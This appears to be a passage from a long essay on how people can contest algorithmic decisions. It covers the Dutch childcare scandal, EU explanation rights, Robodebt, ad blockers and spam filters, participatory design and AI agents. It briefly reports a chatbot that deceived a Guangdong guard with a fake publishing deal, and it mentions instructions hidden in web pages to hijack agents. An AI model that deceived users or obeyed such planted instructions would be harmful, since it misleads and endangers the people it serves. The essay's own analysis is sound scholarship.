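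From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair known nationally. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers about it. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, stopped interpreting the law as requiring full repayment.

The data protection authority supplied evidence that no parent could have obtained alone. In July 2020 it reported that the tax office had used applicants' nationality in the risk model, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary inquiry described "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers. The government resigned in January 2021.

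Parents could have done little of this through individual appeals. A parent could see at most her own file, but finding the pattern required many files, and proving discrimination required access to the model's inputs. The people who had that access took six years to get from the first lawsuits to the inquiry, and Nouws writes that most victims are still waiting for compensation.

### Digital cages

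To find the causes of such failures, researchers at Delft have studied how public bodies build their systems. They use Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak's term "digital cage" for algorithms and linked databases so rigid that they create their own reality, which officials then act on.

One case that Peeters and Widlak studied shows what happens when the fourth step is missing. Somebody had registered a woman's car incorrectly, and because several public bodies relied on the entry, she built up large tax debts at more than one of them. Nobody had told her about the entry, and she could not find out who had made the mistake or which organisation could correct it. Successfully contesting a decision at one office would have helped little while the others kept using the same record.

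In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) studied how digital cages come about by following a group of Dutch municipalities, provinces and government agencies that were writing rules for their own algorithms. They observed ten meetings, interviewed four project leaders, and identified four habits.

- **Technology comes first.** Technical staff or outside suppliers take the lead, and the departments that will use the system depend on their knowledge. Privacy and ethics officers join late and do not control the money.
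- **Nobody settles the values.** Politicians leave it unclear which aims matter most, so engineers make political choices without recognising them as such.
- **Staff see only a tool.** Many do not realise that software can change how officials interpret a policy.
- **Design ends at launch.** Organisations plan in a straight line from development to use, with no regular way back.

The organisations had objection procedures and wanted to improve them by giving better information to the officials who handled objections. But these procedures corrected only individual results, and the organisations had no process for deciding when a wrong result meant that the system needed redesigning.

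These organisations were already concerned about harm, and Nouws and colleagues heard them describe their design work but did not observe it. The study also did not examine the tax office, so it suggests, but cannot establish, how opportunities for correction might have been lost there.

A later Dutch case fits the pattern closely. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. It used an algorithm to select possible cheats, staff narrowed down the selection, and outside firms visited the students' homes. Students could object to DUO and then go to court. Nouws reports that judges annulled most of the accusations. Yet DUO did not test the algorithm for bias, and the problem became public only in 2023, after lawyers noticed how many of the accused had a non-Dutch ethnic background. The first three steps had worked for the students who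 won, but DUO should also have checked how it selected students each time it lost a case.

### Designing for objections

Engineers can make some of this easier. Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023) and grouped the features they found under five headings: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people intervene in a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system.

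In the childcare case, a safeguard could have stopped the tax office from reclaiming a whole allowance before an official spoke to the parent. A scrutiny tool could have let a lawyer change the nationality on an application and see whether the score changed. Such a test might have shown in minutes what González Pérez had to infer from a pile of letters.

Nouws and colleagues also point to "dissent channels", through which citizens could report problems with a system as a whole. Unlike an appeal, this would not require people to show that their own result was wrong. Someone receiving the reports would still need the power to order a redesign. The privacy and ethics officers in the Delft study would not have been enough, because they could not stop a project they objected to.

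A tax office could still restrict or remove any of these features. Whether people can insist on an explanation is a matter of law.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

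CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and showed her a very good score, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new, so CK had to sue again.

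An expert appointed by the second Austrian court thought CK needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the scores the agency had calculated for a year's worth of other cases, so that she could check whether its account was true. The Court of Justice recognised a "genuine right to an explanation", whose main purpose is to let people contest automated decisions. But it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, since most people could not understand them. The agency has to explain which of CK's data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

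If the agency told CK that she would have got the contract had she lived in another district, she could understand this at once and argue that it was unfair. But she could not tell whether it was true, which was the expert's concern. The Court partly addressed this by giving regulators and judges a role. A company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets therefore conflicts with EU law.

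This division of labour is sensible, but it helps only people who reach a regulator or a court. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court does not decide the dispute itself, so CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after she had first won, with the second step still in dispute.

### When the choice itself was the mistake

Explanations of what would have changed a result also leave the aim of the decision unquestioned. Ji objects that researchers studying recourse, the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision, usually accept a given target, such as a good credit score, and ask how a person can reach it, but not why it should count.

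Ji writes mainly about "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's word for choices that transform a life and are hard to undo. People have an "illusion of opting" when they appear to make such a choice but an AI system has already defined which futures look realistic. Ji recounts the case of a security guard in Guangdong, China, whose chatbot praised his poems and promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It named a place to meet the agent, but nobody came. The man printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation, because there was no decision he could appeal.

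The idea fits the Dutch parents poorly because they had no illusion of having chosen anything. Ji also argues from philosophy and does not measure how common the illusion is. But one of Ji's proposed remedies, "counterfactual reparation", suits the parents well. It means restoring the alternatives that a person lost, for instance by giving her a second chance at a path that a system closed off. In interviews that Nouws summarises, five victims of the childcare scandal describe damage to their health, their relationships and their children's chance to grow up in peace. Returning the allowance corrects the tax office's records but does little to repair this damage.

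### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in CK applies only to solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling include some credit scores. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. A person can therefore ask for an explanation even if an official carefully reviewed the case.

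Under the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and the decision's main elements. The decision must have had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that these restrictions may limit the right's practical effect.

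The right in Article 86 probably has almost no practical effect for now. It applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Until then, it is hard to see which systems a person could invoke the right against.

An explanation also does not change a decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the right to an explanation. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that people first ask for an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly when they refuse.

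Explaining decisions without being asked would help people who do not know that a system was involved. A complaint to the authority is a weaker remedy, because the authority's job is to enforce the AI Act. It might find that a bank used poor data but not order it to grant the loan.

### Who can invoke what

So a duty can exist on paper without helping the person it is meant to protect very much. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) propose four questions for testing any rule about AI: who is affected, what harm somebody tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct it. The first two concern what the government can see, and the last two concern what the affected person can do.

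A case study of North Carolina drew on 49 documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of the council that advises the state on AI. One North Carolina policy says that an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom its AI may affect, but also that the policy creates no enforceable right. If an agency gives no notice, its superiors can object, but the people affected cannot enforce the requirement.

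The table applies the same test to some of the rules discussed here.

| Rule | What it promises | Who can insist on it |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's AI policy | Notice that an agency used AI | Officials only |
| North Carolina's benefits appeal | Hearings and judicial review | The claimant, who may not know that AI played a part |
| Colorado's 2026 AI law | Notice, correction and human review | The state's attorney general, since individuals cannot sue |
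| GDPR right of access | An explanation of an automated decision | The person affected |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of AI's role in a decision | The person affected, probably from December 2027 |

The form of a rule also affects how long it lasts. In 2024 the American federal government told its agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI. A new memorandum dropped that requirement in April 2025 but still required agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems. European rights are in legislation, so they are harder to remove, but they arrive slowly.

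Gaikwad and colleagues worry that inventories and public plans may win people's trust before anyone can challenge a decision, which they call "legitimacy before protection". They have not shown that this happens, and they interviewed council members but no benefit claimants. North Carolina has promised in its plan to set up a public feedback mechanism by the end of December 2026, which will be an early test. The mechanism will not help claimants if the people who receive the feedback cannot correct anything.

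### Whether appeals help those who need them

Even an enforceable right may mostly help people who are confident, well informed and able to wait. CK pursued a €10 phone contract through several courts, which few people would do. Ji notes that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer trusted guides and less experience of institutions, and that mistakes harm them more.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows this. The government looked for people who had received too much in benefits by dividing their annual income by 26 and comparing the result with each fortnight's payment. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job, the formula gave her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing and was entitled to help. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Nouws reports that many people paid because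 they did not know where to appeal or had heard that appealing was hopeless.

The government settled individually with people who contested their debts, which ended their cases before a judge could rule on the formula. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero.

But Masterton had a lawyer from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service that also represented Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded in Amato's case that her debt, which rested on averaged income, was unlawful. A class action then won refunds and compensation for hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had never appealed. An organisation with many clients can keep looking for a case that decides the legal principle, even when each claimant has good reason to settle.

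Legal aid and collective claims can offset much of the inequality, though in Australia this took more than three years. They work less well when people complain separately. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that its faulty accounting software had created, and these branch operators did not know how many others had complained of the same problem. In the Netherlands, even excellent lawyers were of limited use while the courts accepted the rule requiring full repayment.

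A more direct remedy is to make one person's successful appeal count for others. Imagine that an agency wrongly tells 1,000 people that they owe a debt, that 100 of them appeal, and that 90 win. The agency can report that its appeals process corrects nine errors in ten, but 910 people still have a debt they do not owe. If a certain number of successful appeals on the same ground obliged the agency to review all similar cases, the 900 who did not appeal would benefit too. Such a review should be easier for automated errors than for human ones, which vary from one official to the next. Robodebt used the same formula for everyone, so once the government conceded that the formula was unlawful, it could search its records for the other people it had charged.

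## Controlling systems together

The Australian government refunded the people Robodebt's formula had wrongly charged, but it could still write the next formula without consulting them. Appeals and feed settings mostly address how a rule affects one person. Changing the rule itself usually takes a group, so laws and institutions have to support groups as well as individuals.

### More than many people with a setting

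Collective agency is a group's capacity to decide together and, by acting on the decision, make a difference that its members could not make separately. Suppose a million TikTok users press "Not Interested" on betting videos. Their feeds change, but the company's engineers still decide how much the button counts, and the users know nothing about one another. If the users had an association that could bargain with TikTok over this, they would have some collective agency, even if few of them ever pressed the button.

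Choices that people make separately can still have a combined effect. A company may change its product because customers are leaving, but it has to guess why, and the customers have not agreed on what they want instead.

Collective agency can also reduce an individual's control. If the association persuaded TikTok to remove all betting videos, a member who enjoyed them would lose them. She would have had a vote, but she would have less control over her own feed than before.

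Individual rights often depend on groups too, as Bits of Freedom's case against Meta under the Digital Services Act showed.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied how groups gain and lose this kind of power. To learn what may happen to AI agents, they compared four older technologies that promised to act for users: ad blockers, spam filters, automated investment advisers and large platforms' recommender systems. Recommenders serve mainly as a contrast, because the platforms controlled the data, servers and goals from the start, and users had no collective power to lose.

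### The lists behind ad blockers

When a browser opens a news page, it also requests material from other companies' servers, including advertisements and trackers, which record what people do online. An ad blocker is a small program added to the browser that compares each request with a list of rules, cancels those that match, and hides the gaps this leaves on the page. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, cites an estimate that 31.5 per cent of internet users have an ad blocker.

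Few people who use ad blockers write their own filtering rules. Many rely on EasyList, which a small group of volunteers maintains with contributions from the public. Anyone can read the list, propose a change or argue that a rule is wrong, and someone who loses the argument can copy the list and maintain a different version. The rules settled through this public process take effect in millions of browsers.

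The arrangement had faults. According to research that Gamba and colleagues review, a wrongly blocked item could stay blocked for weeks or months, and about 90 per cent of EasyList's rules for blocking requests did nothing in typical browsing. A group of users can also exercise agency at other people's expense, as happened with publishers, who lost advertising income when many news sites were already short of money.

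In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, started a programme called Acceptable Ads. Adblock Plus would by default show advertisements that met criteria for size, placement, animation and labelling, and Eyeo charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Publishers sued in Germany, where the courts ruled that both the blocking and the fees were lawful. Gamba and colleagues argue that the programme changed the question from whether users may block advertising to which formats qualify and how much advertisers must pay.

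That is true of Adblock Plus, but users could still switch to another blocker. Raymond Hill kept his own, uBlock Origin, out of the programme. His blocker let people choose among the community's lists, write their own rules, and allow or block individual items on a site.

Google then brought ad blocking into its browser, Chrome. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group co-founded by Google, published standards for advertisements. Since 2019 Chrome has filtered out violating ads for every user. The coalition gave no formal seat to consumer groups or the volunteers who maintain ad-blocking lists. Google is the largest seller of the advertising these standards cover.

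### What Chrome's Manifest V3 changed

An extension can do only what the browser's extension interface allows. Under Chrome's older rules, Manifest V2, a blocker's code could examine each request as it happened and could cancel it. Manifest V3 instead requires the blocker to give Chrome its rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google also capped the number of rules.

Developers of ad blockers jointly objected in *Feedback from the ad blocking community on the proposed changes* that the proposed maximum of 30,000 rules was too low even for EasyList. According to Google's *Content filtering*, that list now has around 35,000 network rules.

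The change took years. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the company disabled the older extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and scheduled the last of them for removal from its store on 31 August 2026.

In the best available test, *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the old and new versions of four ad blockers on 114 websites. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer advertisements and 1.6 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Placeholders for missing advertisements appeared more often with the new versions. The results do not support EFF's (2021) prediction that some tracker blockers would have "greatly reduced capabilities", or Gamba and colleagues' claim that this happened.

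However, the experiment looked mainly at display advertisements on home pages and used the blockers' default settings, so it could not measure the effect on people who adjust those settings, who seem to have lost the most. According to a post on the Privacy Guides forum, users of uBlock Origin Lite, the replacement for uBlock Origin on Chrome, could not write their own filters, import outside lists or change the settings for a single site, and the filter lists updated only when the extension did. Later versions restored some of these functions, including a way for technically skilled users to add rules.

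A typical Chrome user may therefore see no more advertisements than before, even though the people who write and test rules have fewer tools. Counting blocked advertisements would not reveal that loss unless the lists got worse.

Google did respond to objections. In *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3*, Google explains that makers of ad blockers brought it data through a community group that includes other browser companies. One of them, AdGuard, reported that popular filter lists changed more than 2,600 times a week. Developers had asked Google to let users switch on 20 lists at once instead of 10, and it allowed 50. It also let a blocker add up to 30,000 low-risk rules between updates, instead of 5,000. If a user has only one such extension, it can now load up to 330,000 built-in rules.

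The developers achieved this by organising and sharing evidence, which suggests that Chrome was more open to challenge than Gamba and colleagues imply. Google still made the decision, however. It allowed more lists than the developers had asked for, but did not give extensions back the general power to decide on each request.

### Whether security and speed explain it

Google explained the change differently. On the Chromium Blog, the Chrome team argued that people should not have to expose their emails and photos to an extension to block content. A blocker that only supplies rules does not need access to them. The team also expected the browser to run faster if it applied the rules itself.

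These are reasonable aims, and some extensions have stolen data. But EFF (2019) pointed out that Manifest V3 would still let extensions observe which pages people visit and what the pages contain, so an extension could still sell browsing histories. As for speed, *Privacy vs. Profit* cites earlier research by Kevin Borgolte and Nick Feamster, who found that the old ad blockers did not slow browsers significantly.

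Unlike Chrome, Mozilla's Firefox kept the older interface, and uBlock Origin still works there in full. Firefox's manager for add-ons said in 2020 that malicious add-ons had been manageable. So another browser maker facing similar risks could choose differently, although a browser as popular as Chrome may attract more criminals.

In June 2026, TechSpot reported a further reason for dropping the old extensions: Devlin Cronin, a Google engineer, considered the old code too complex to maintain. Opera, a smaller browser, will also lose the old extensions because it is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Brave uses Chromium too, but its developers built the community's lists directly into the browser.

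Security and maintenance probably explain part of Google's decision, but not why Google could make it alone for most people who browse the web. A sincere engineer with no interest in advertising would have had the same power over what users can block, and users would have found it just as hard to object.

### Cleaner inboxes and fewer arguments

In the 1990s, email server operators began to share blocklists, which are databases of addresses known to send spam. Volunteer organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop published them, and any operator could subscribe. The criteria were fairly transparent, and a sender on a list could ask to be removed. People argued about the lists in technical forums and sometimes in court.

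Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, cutting off every customer of a provider, or even a region, because of a few spammers. Critics called this "digital redlining", after the practice of refusing services to entire neighbourhoods.

From the mid-2000s, spammers sent messages through large networks of hijacked home computers. Large email providers such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo responded with classifiers, software that learns from examples to tell spam from other mail. The classifiers improved as they learned from more messages, which gave these providers an advantage no group of volunteers could match. Spam in their users' inboxes fell substantially.

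Objecting to spam filtering decisions became much harder. Gamba and colleagues report that senders get no explanation from the filtering systems when a message fails to arrive. The industry now coordinates its standards largely through the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), which restricts membership and does not publish its proceedings. For example, a village choir that runs its own mail server can neither read the rule that sent its newsletter to the spam folder nor join the discussion about that rule.

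Gamba and colleagues conclude that inboxes got better while the organised capacity to challenge filtering collapsed. "Collapsed" is a little strong, since Spamhaus still publishes blocklists. That capacity also belonged mostly to the administrators and senders who argued over the old lists. Ordinary email users, who had little part in those arguments, got the cleaner inboxes they wanted, while small senders suffered most of the harm.

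A rival explanation is that better technology replaced worse. This explains the switch to classifiers well, because published lists of addresses could not keep up with millions of hijacked computers. Gamba and colleagues accept that classifiers worked better, but say they cannot tell from their cases whether reducing spam required the loss of organised challenge.

There is a case for keeping a classifier's details secret, since a spammer who knew exactly how it worked could write messages to get past it. But a provider could keep those details secret and still let an independent body hear senders' complaints and order corrections. The superiority of the classifiers does not explain why senders lack such a body, or why the industry's forum is closed.

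### Three conditions for challenging a system

Gamba and colleagues call the common pattern depoliticisation, a term from political science. A question that people could argue about becomes a technical specification or a matter for experts, and the public loses the means to challenge the answer together. For example, someone who objects to a limit on filtering rules must first persuade others that someone chose it.

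They think a group can form and keep the capacity to challenge a system under three conditions.

1. **Public observability.** The group can do the necessary work with information that it can get without the company's cooperation. Anyone can see which server an advertisement comes from, whereas only Gmail can see how millions of its users treat a message.
2. **Independent infrastructure.** The group can put its knowledge to use on technology that the company does not control. Firefox provides this for EasyList.
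3. **Governance that sustains challenge.** People have a formal way to dispute a decision and get it changed. EasyList's contributors could do this, while M3AAWG shuts out most of the senders whom its standards affect.

The table gives a simplified version of their assessment.

| Technology | Public observability | Independent infrastructure | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes | In Firefox, less so in Chrome | Open for community lists, closed for Chrome's ad standards |
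| Spam filters | Lost when providers turned to private data | No longer enough by itself | Once open, now closed |
| Large platforms' recommenders | Never | Never | Never |
| Automated investment advisers | Since regulators required it | Never | Open, through regulators |

Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, ask customers about their goals and attitude to risk, then put their money into a standard portfolio. Customers cannot run the service themselves, but regulators make rules for it in public. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invites public comments on proposed rules, and people can challenge the final ones in court. In Europe, the investment law MiFID II made the criteria for judging a customer's attitude to risk public in 2018.

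Open rule-making did not guarantee better advice. Audits from about 2018 to 2020 found that some questions had no effect on the result, and that two services could give a customer the same risk label but substantially different portfolios. Gamba and colleagues believe the companies had shifted their discretion to details the rules did not cover. But some of these audits date from the year the European law took effect, so they may describe practices from before the law rather than a response to it.

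Companies can use an open procedure too. The SEC proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to algorithms. Customers could argue their case, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

Depoliticisation describes well what happened to spam filtering and to ad blocking in Chrome. Gamba and colleagues also claim that it is a general tendency wherever the owners of infrastructure have a commercial interest in what users' software can do. Two declines, one of them limited to certain browsers, are weak evidence for that. But the claim is testable, and they say they would have to revise it if a group kept its power to challenge a system for a long time without the three conditions.

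### Letting people vote on where food goes

In all these cases, people contest a system after it is built. Another approach is to involve them in the design. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters.

Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often picked whichever organisation came to mind, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to share the food more fairly, but staff were unsure how to weigh a recipient's need against a volunteer's driving time.

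Over a year, the researchers took 23 participants through a four-step process: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen of them completed all the individual sessions.

1. **Choosing the factors.** From earlier interviews, the researchers selected eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the time since its last donation.
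2. **Modelling each person's priorities.** Participants chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, 40 to 50 times in the first session. Software learned how much weight each person gave to each factor. In another session, participants wrote their own scoring rules.
3. **Picking a model.** Participants saw how both models worked and where they disagreed, then chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
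4. **Voting.** For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings.

One participant's choice shows why the third step was worthwhile. The learned model correctly predicted 90 per cent of the answers given by this participant, who came from a recipient organisation, while his own rules predicted only 76 per cent. He still chose the rules, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than from his reactions to particular cases.

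The software combines the rankings using the Borda count. If there are *m* possible recipients, the first in a model's ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Nearly all the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

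In this invented example, three organisations could receive a donation, and everyone within a group agrees. The table shows the points from each vote.

| Group | Votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Donors | 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Votes × points | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

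The shelter wins although only the volunteers put it first, because nobody puts it last. The method favours options that most people can accept.

The weights still left the largest share of power with the people who already ran the service. The three staff members shared 46 votes, or about 15 each, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. Participants defended this by arguing that staff knew the whole operation best.

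Lee and colleagues then ran the software on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what staff had actually done.

| Measure | Staff | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to a typical (median) organisation over five months | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
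| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The software spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer drives. This was a simulation, though, and staff may have had reasons for their choices that the records do not show. Lee and colleagues also did not compare the software with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone. Any sensible formula that counted both need and distance might have done better than overworked staff. The experiment therefore shows that a group of non-programmers can produce a good algorithm, but not that their participation made it better.

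Participation had other benefits. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but one staff member began to doubt this after seeing the volunteers' models. She suspected that she had been hearing only from people who complained. Staff also discovered that they disagreed with each other about which organisations should come first.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. That was a practical decision, but it left out the group with the most at stake. People who rely on the food can have a view on whether large pantries should take priority over small ones without understanding delivery routes.

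### When participation stops at consultation

Critics of participation object that organisations often ask for people's opinions and then do as they like. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people are in the lower half, because officials can ignore what they hear. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that most efforts to involve people in AI are on those two rungs.

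WeBuildAI aimed to give participants more direct control, since their models voted on each delivery and no engineer had to interpret their opinions. But a staff member still made the final choice from the top twelve recommendations. Almost all participants liked this, partly because a person might have information that the software lacked. The charity could also choose not to use the algorithm.

Consultation, like the public plans that worry Gaikwad and colleagues, can win people's trust without giving them power. Eight of the participants became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard its decisions were. All of them said that being included made them trust the algorithm more, though it had not yet directed any deliveries. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered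 most to her.

This case is benign because the charity wanted to share food more fairly and depended on its volunteers' goodwill. But a company whose profits conflict with its users' wishes could hold the same workshops and gain the same trust while changing very little.

Being consulted is still better than being ignored. The makers of ad blockers could only advise Google, but they got it to raise the rule limits. Google had little to lose by agreeing, however. When an organisation has a strong reason to refuse, people need a power that it cannot ignore.

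### A veto over monitoring at work

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this broadly, so the requirement covers any software capable of monitoring employees, whatever the employer intends to use it for.

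If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. An employer who goes ahead without an agreement risks a court order to stop.

Suppose a warehouse employer wants software to rank its packers by speed. The employer can tell a single packer who objects to find another job, but it has to bargain with the works council. The council can refuse its agreement until the employer accepts, for example, that managers will see only team averages and that nobody will lose a job because of a ranking, though it may not get all of this from the committee.

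The law also deals with practical obstacles to collective agency. The employer pays the council's necessary costs, and council members have special protection against dismissal. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been entitled to an outside expert, also at the employer's expense.

German works councils pose a problem for Gamba and colleagues' three conditions. A council usually has no independent infrastructure, because the employer controls the software and servers. It also depends on the employer for much of its information, which the law requires the employer to provide. Yet councils have had the right to co-determine monitoring technology since 1972. Gamba and colleagues hold that formal permission to challenge a system matters less than the material conditions for doing so. The German example suggests that a legal veto can make up for missing infrastructure if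 courts enforce it.

The veto has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court found no monitoring, because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts. Employees may have had other reasons to want a say over ChatGPT, but this part of the law protects them only against monitoring.

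Many workers also have no council. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has one, although these tend to be large and employ roughly two in five workers. The system does not cover self-employed couriers. For platform workers generally, the Platform Work Directive requires companies to inform and consult representatives but does not give those representatives a comparable veto.

The arrangement would be hard to copy for a feed, because employees share a workplace and know their colleagues, while TikTok's viewers are scattered and mostly anonymous to one another. Child Benefit claimants would be easier to organise, since HMRC already has a list of them. HMRC could let them elect a panel whose agreement it would need before using a new data match to suspend payments. Such a panel would have had good reason to insist on keeping the payroll check. It might also have delayed action against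 claimants who were not entitled to the money, so Parliament would have to decide how long a panel could withhold agreement and who should settle the dispute.

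## Delegating choices to AI agents

Most Child Benefit claimants will never have a panel to bargain for them, but an AI agent could help them. An AI agent is software that plans a task and uses other programs to carry it out on a person's behalf. A mother could give an agent HMRC's 14-page letter and access to her email. The agent could look for evidence that she had been in Britain, draft answers to the 70 questions, and show her the answers before sending them.

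Many other remedies require time and skill that people don't have, and an agent can supply some of both. Pop Stefanija borrows four steps from Greimas: wanting, knowing, being able and doing. An agent can take over much of the last three, which leaves the user with little more than the wanting. The user also moves into John's position in Greimas's example sentence, deciding what should happen while the software carries it out.

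Delegation extends a person's agency if she can inspect what the agent does, revise her instructions and take the task back. People already use solicitors and travel agents on these terms. It is harder to tell whether delegation extends her agency when an AI agent also shapes what she wants. Suppose it tells the mother that claims like hers rarely succeed, and she gives up. She could have inspected every step, and she made the final decision, but her wish to give up came partly from the software. A solicitor might have influenced her too, so influence alone is no objection, but it matters whether she can recognise it and check the reasons for it.

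### Ordering dinner through a Dot

Meta released an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026), and OpenAI introduced its Dots three weeks later. Both can access a user's emails, logins and calendar, as Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

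*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot helps someone who is working through dinner. The table divides the demonstration into stages.

| Stage | What the Dot does | What the user can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Detects that she is working late and checks her calendar | Whether to connect the calendar in the first place |
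| Searching | Looks for food, using tools that can read but not change anything | Whether to redirect or stop the work, if she is watching |
| Shortlisting | Suggests two meals with prices | Little, unless she asks for more |
| Choosing | Waits | Which meal to have, or neither |
| Ordering | Pulls up the order | Whether to approve it |

When an AI agent shortlists meals from two restaurants and asks a user to approve the order, that approval protects her money well. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that agents can pay without access to the user's card details. But approval gives her much less control over the shortlist. If 60 restaurants deliver to her address, the agent has already discarded 58. She can ask for a particular curry if she craves one, but if she has no firm preference, she will probably take one of the two meals.

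Few people would mind an agent narrowing their options for dinner, but OpenAI's Dots agents can also watch for apartments that match a budget and other requirements, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A tenant can't ask about an apartment the software never showed her, and she may not learn that slightly different requirements would have included it.

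Withdrawing permission is also more complicated than giving it. A Dot needs approval to use a saved login, but then stays signed in to the website until the session expires or the user clears her cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). For apps connected to ChatGPT, users can choose settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", though not every app offers every setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing a setting does not revoke access already granted. To revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account. A user who switches back to "Always ask" may think she has withdrawn access when she has only required the software to ask before using it.

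Other people can also interfere by hiding instructions for agents in web pages. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI's protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

A user can therefore have several roles at once. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) cites a scale of agent autonomy on which the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The Dot's owner is an approver when the Dot buys dinner and at most an observer while it searches. The 16 workers interviewed for the paper included bankers who had to explain loan decisions that software had made. An agent's user may be in a similar position if the agent sends a tactless email from her account, since the recipient will expect her to answer for it.

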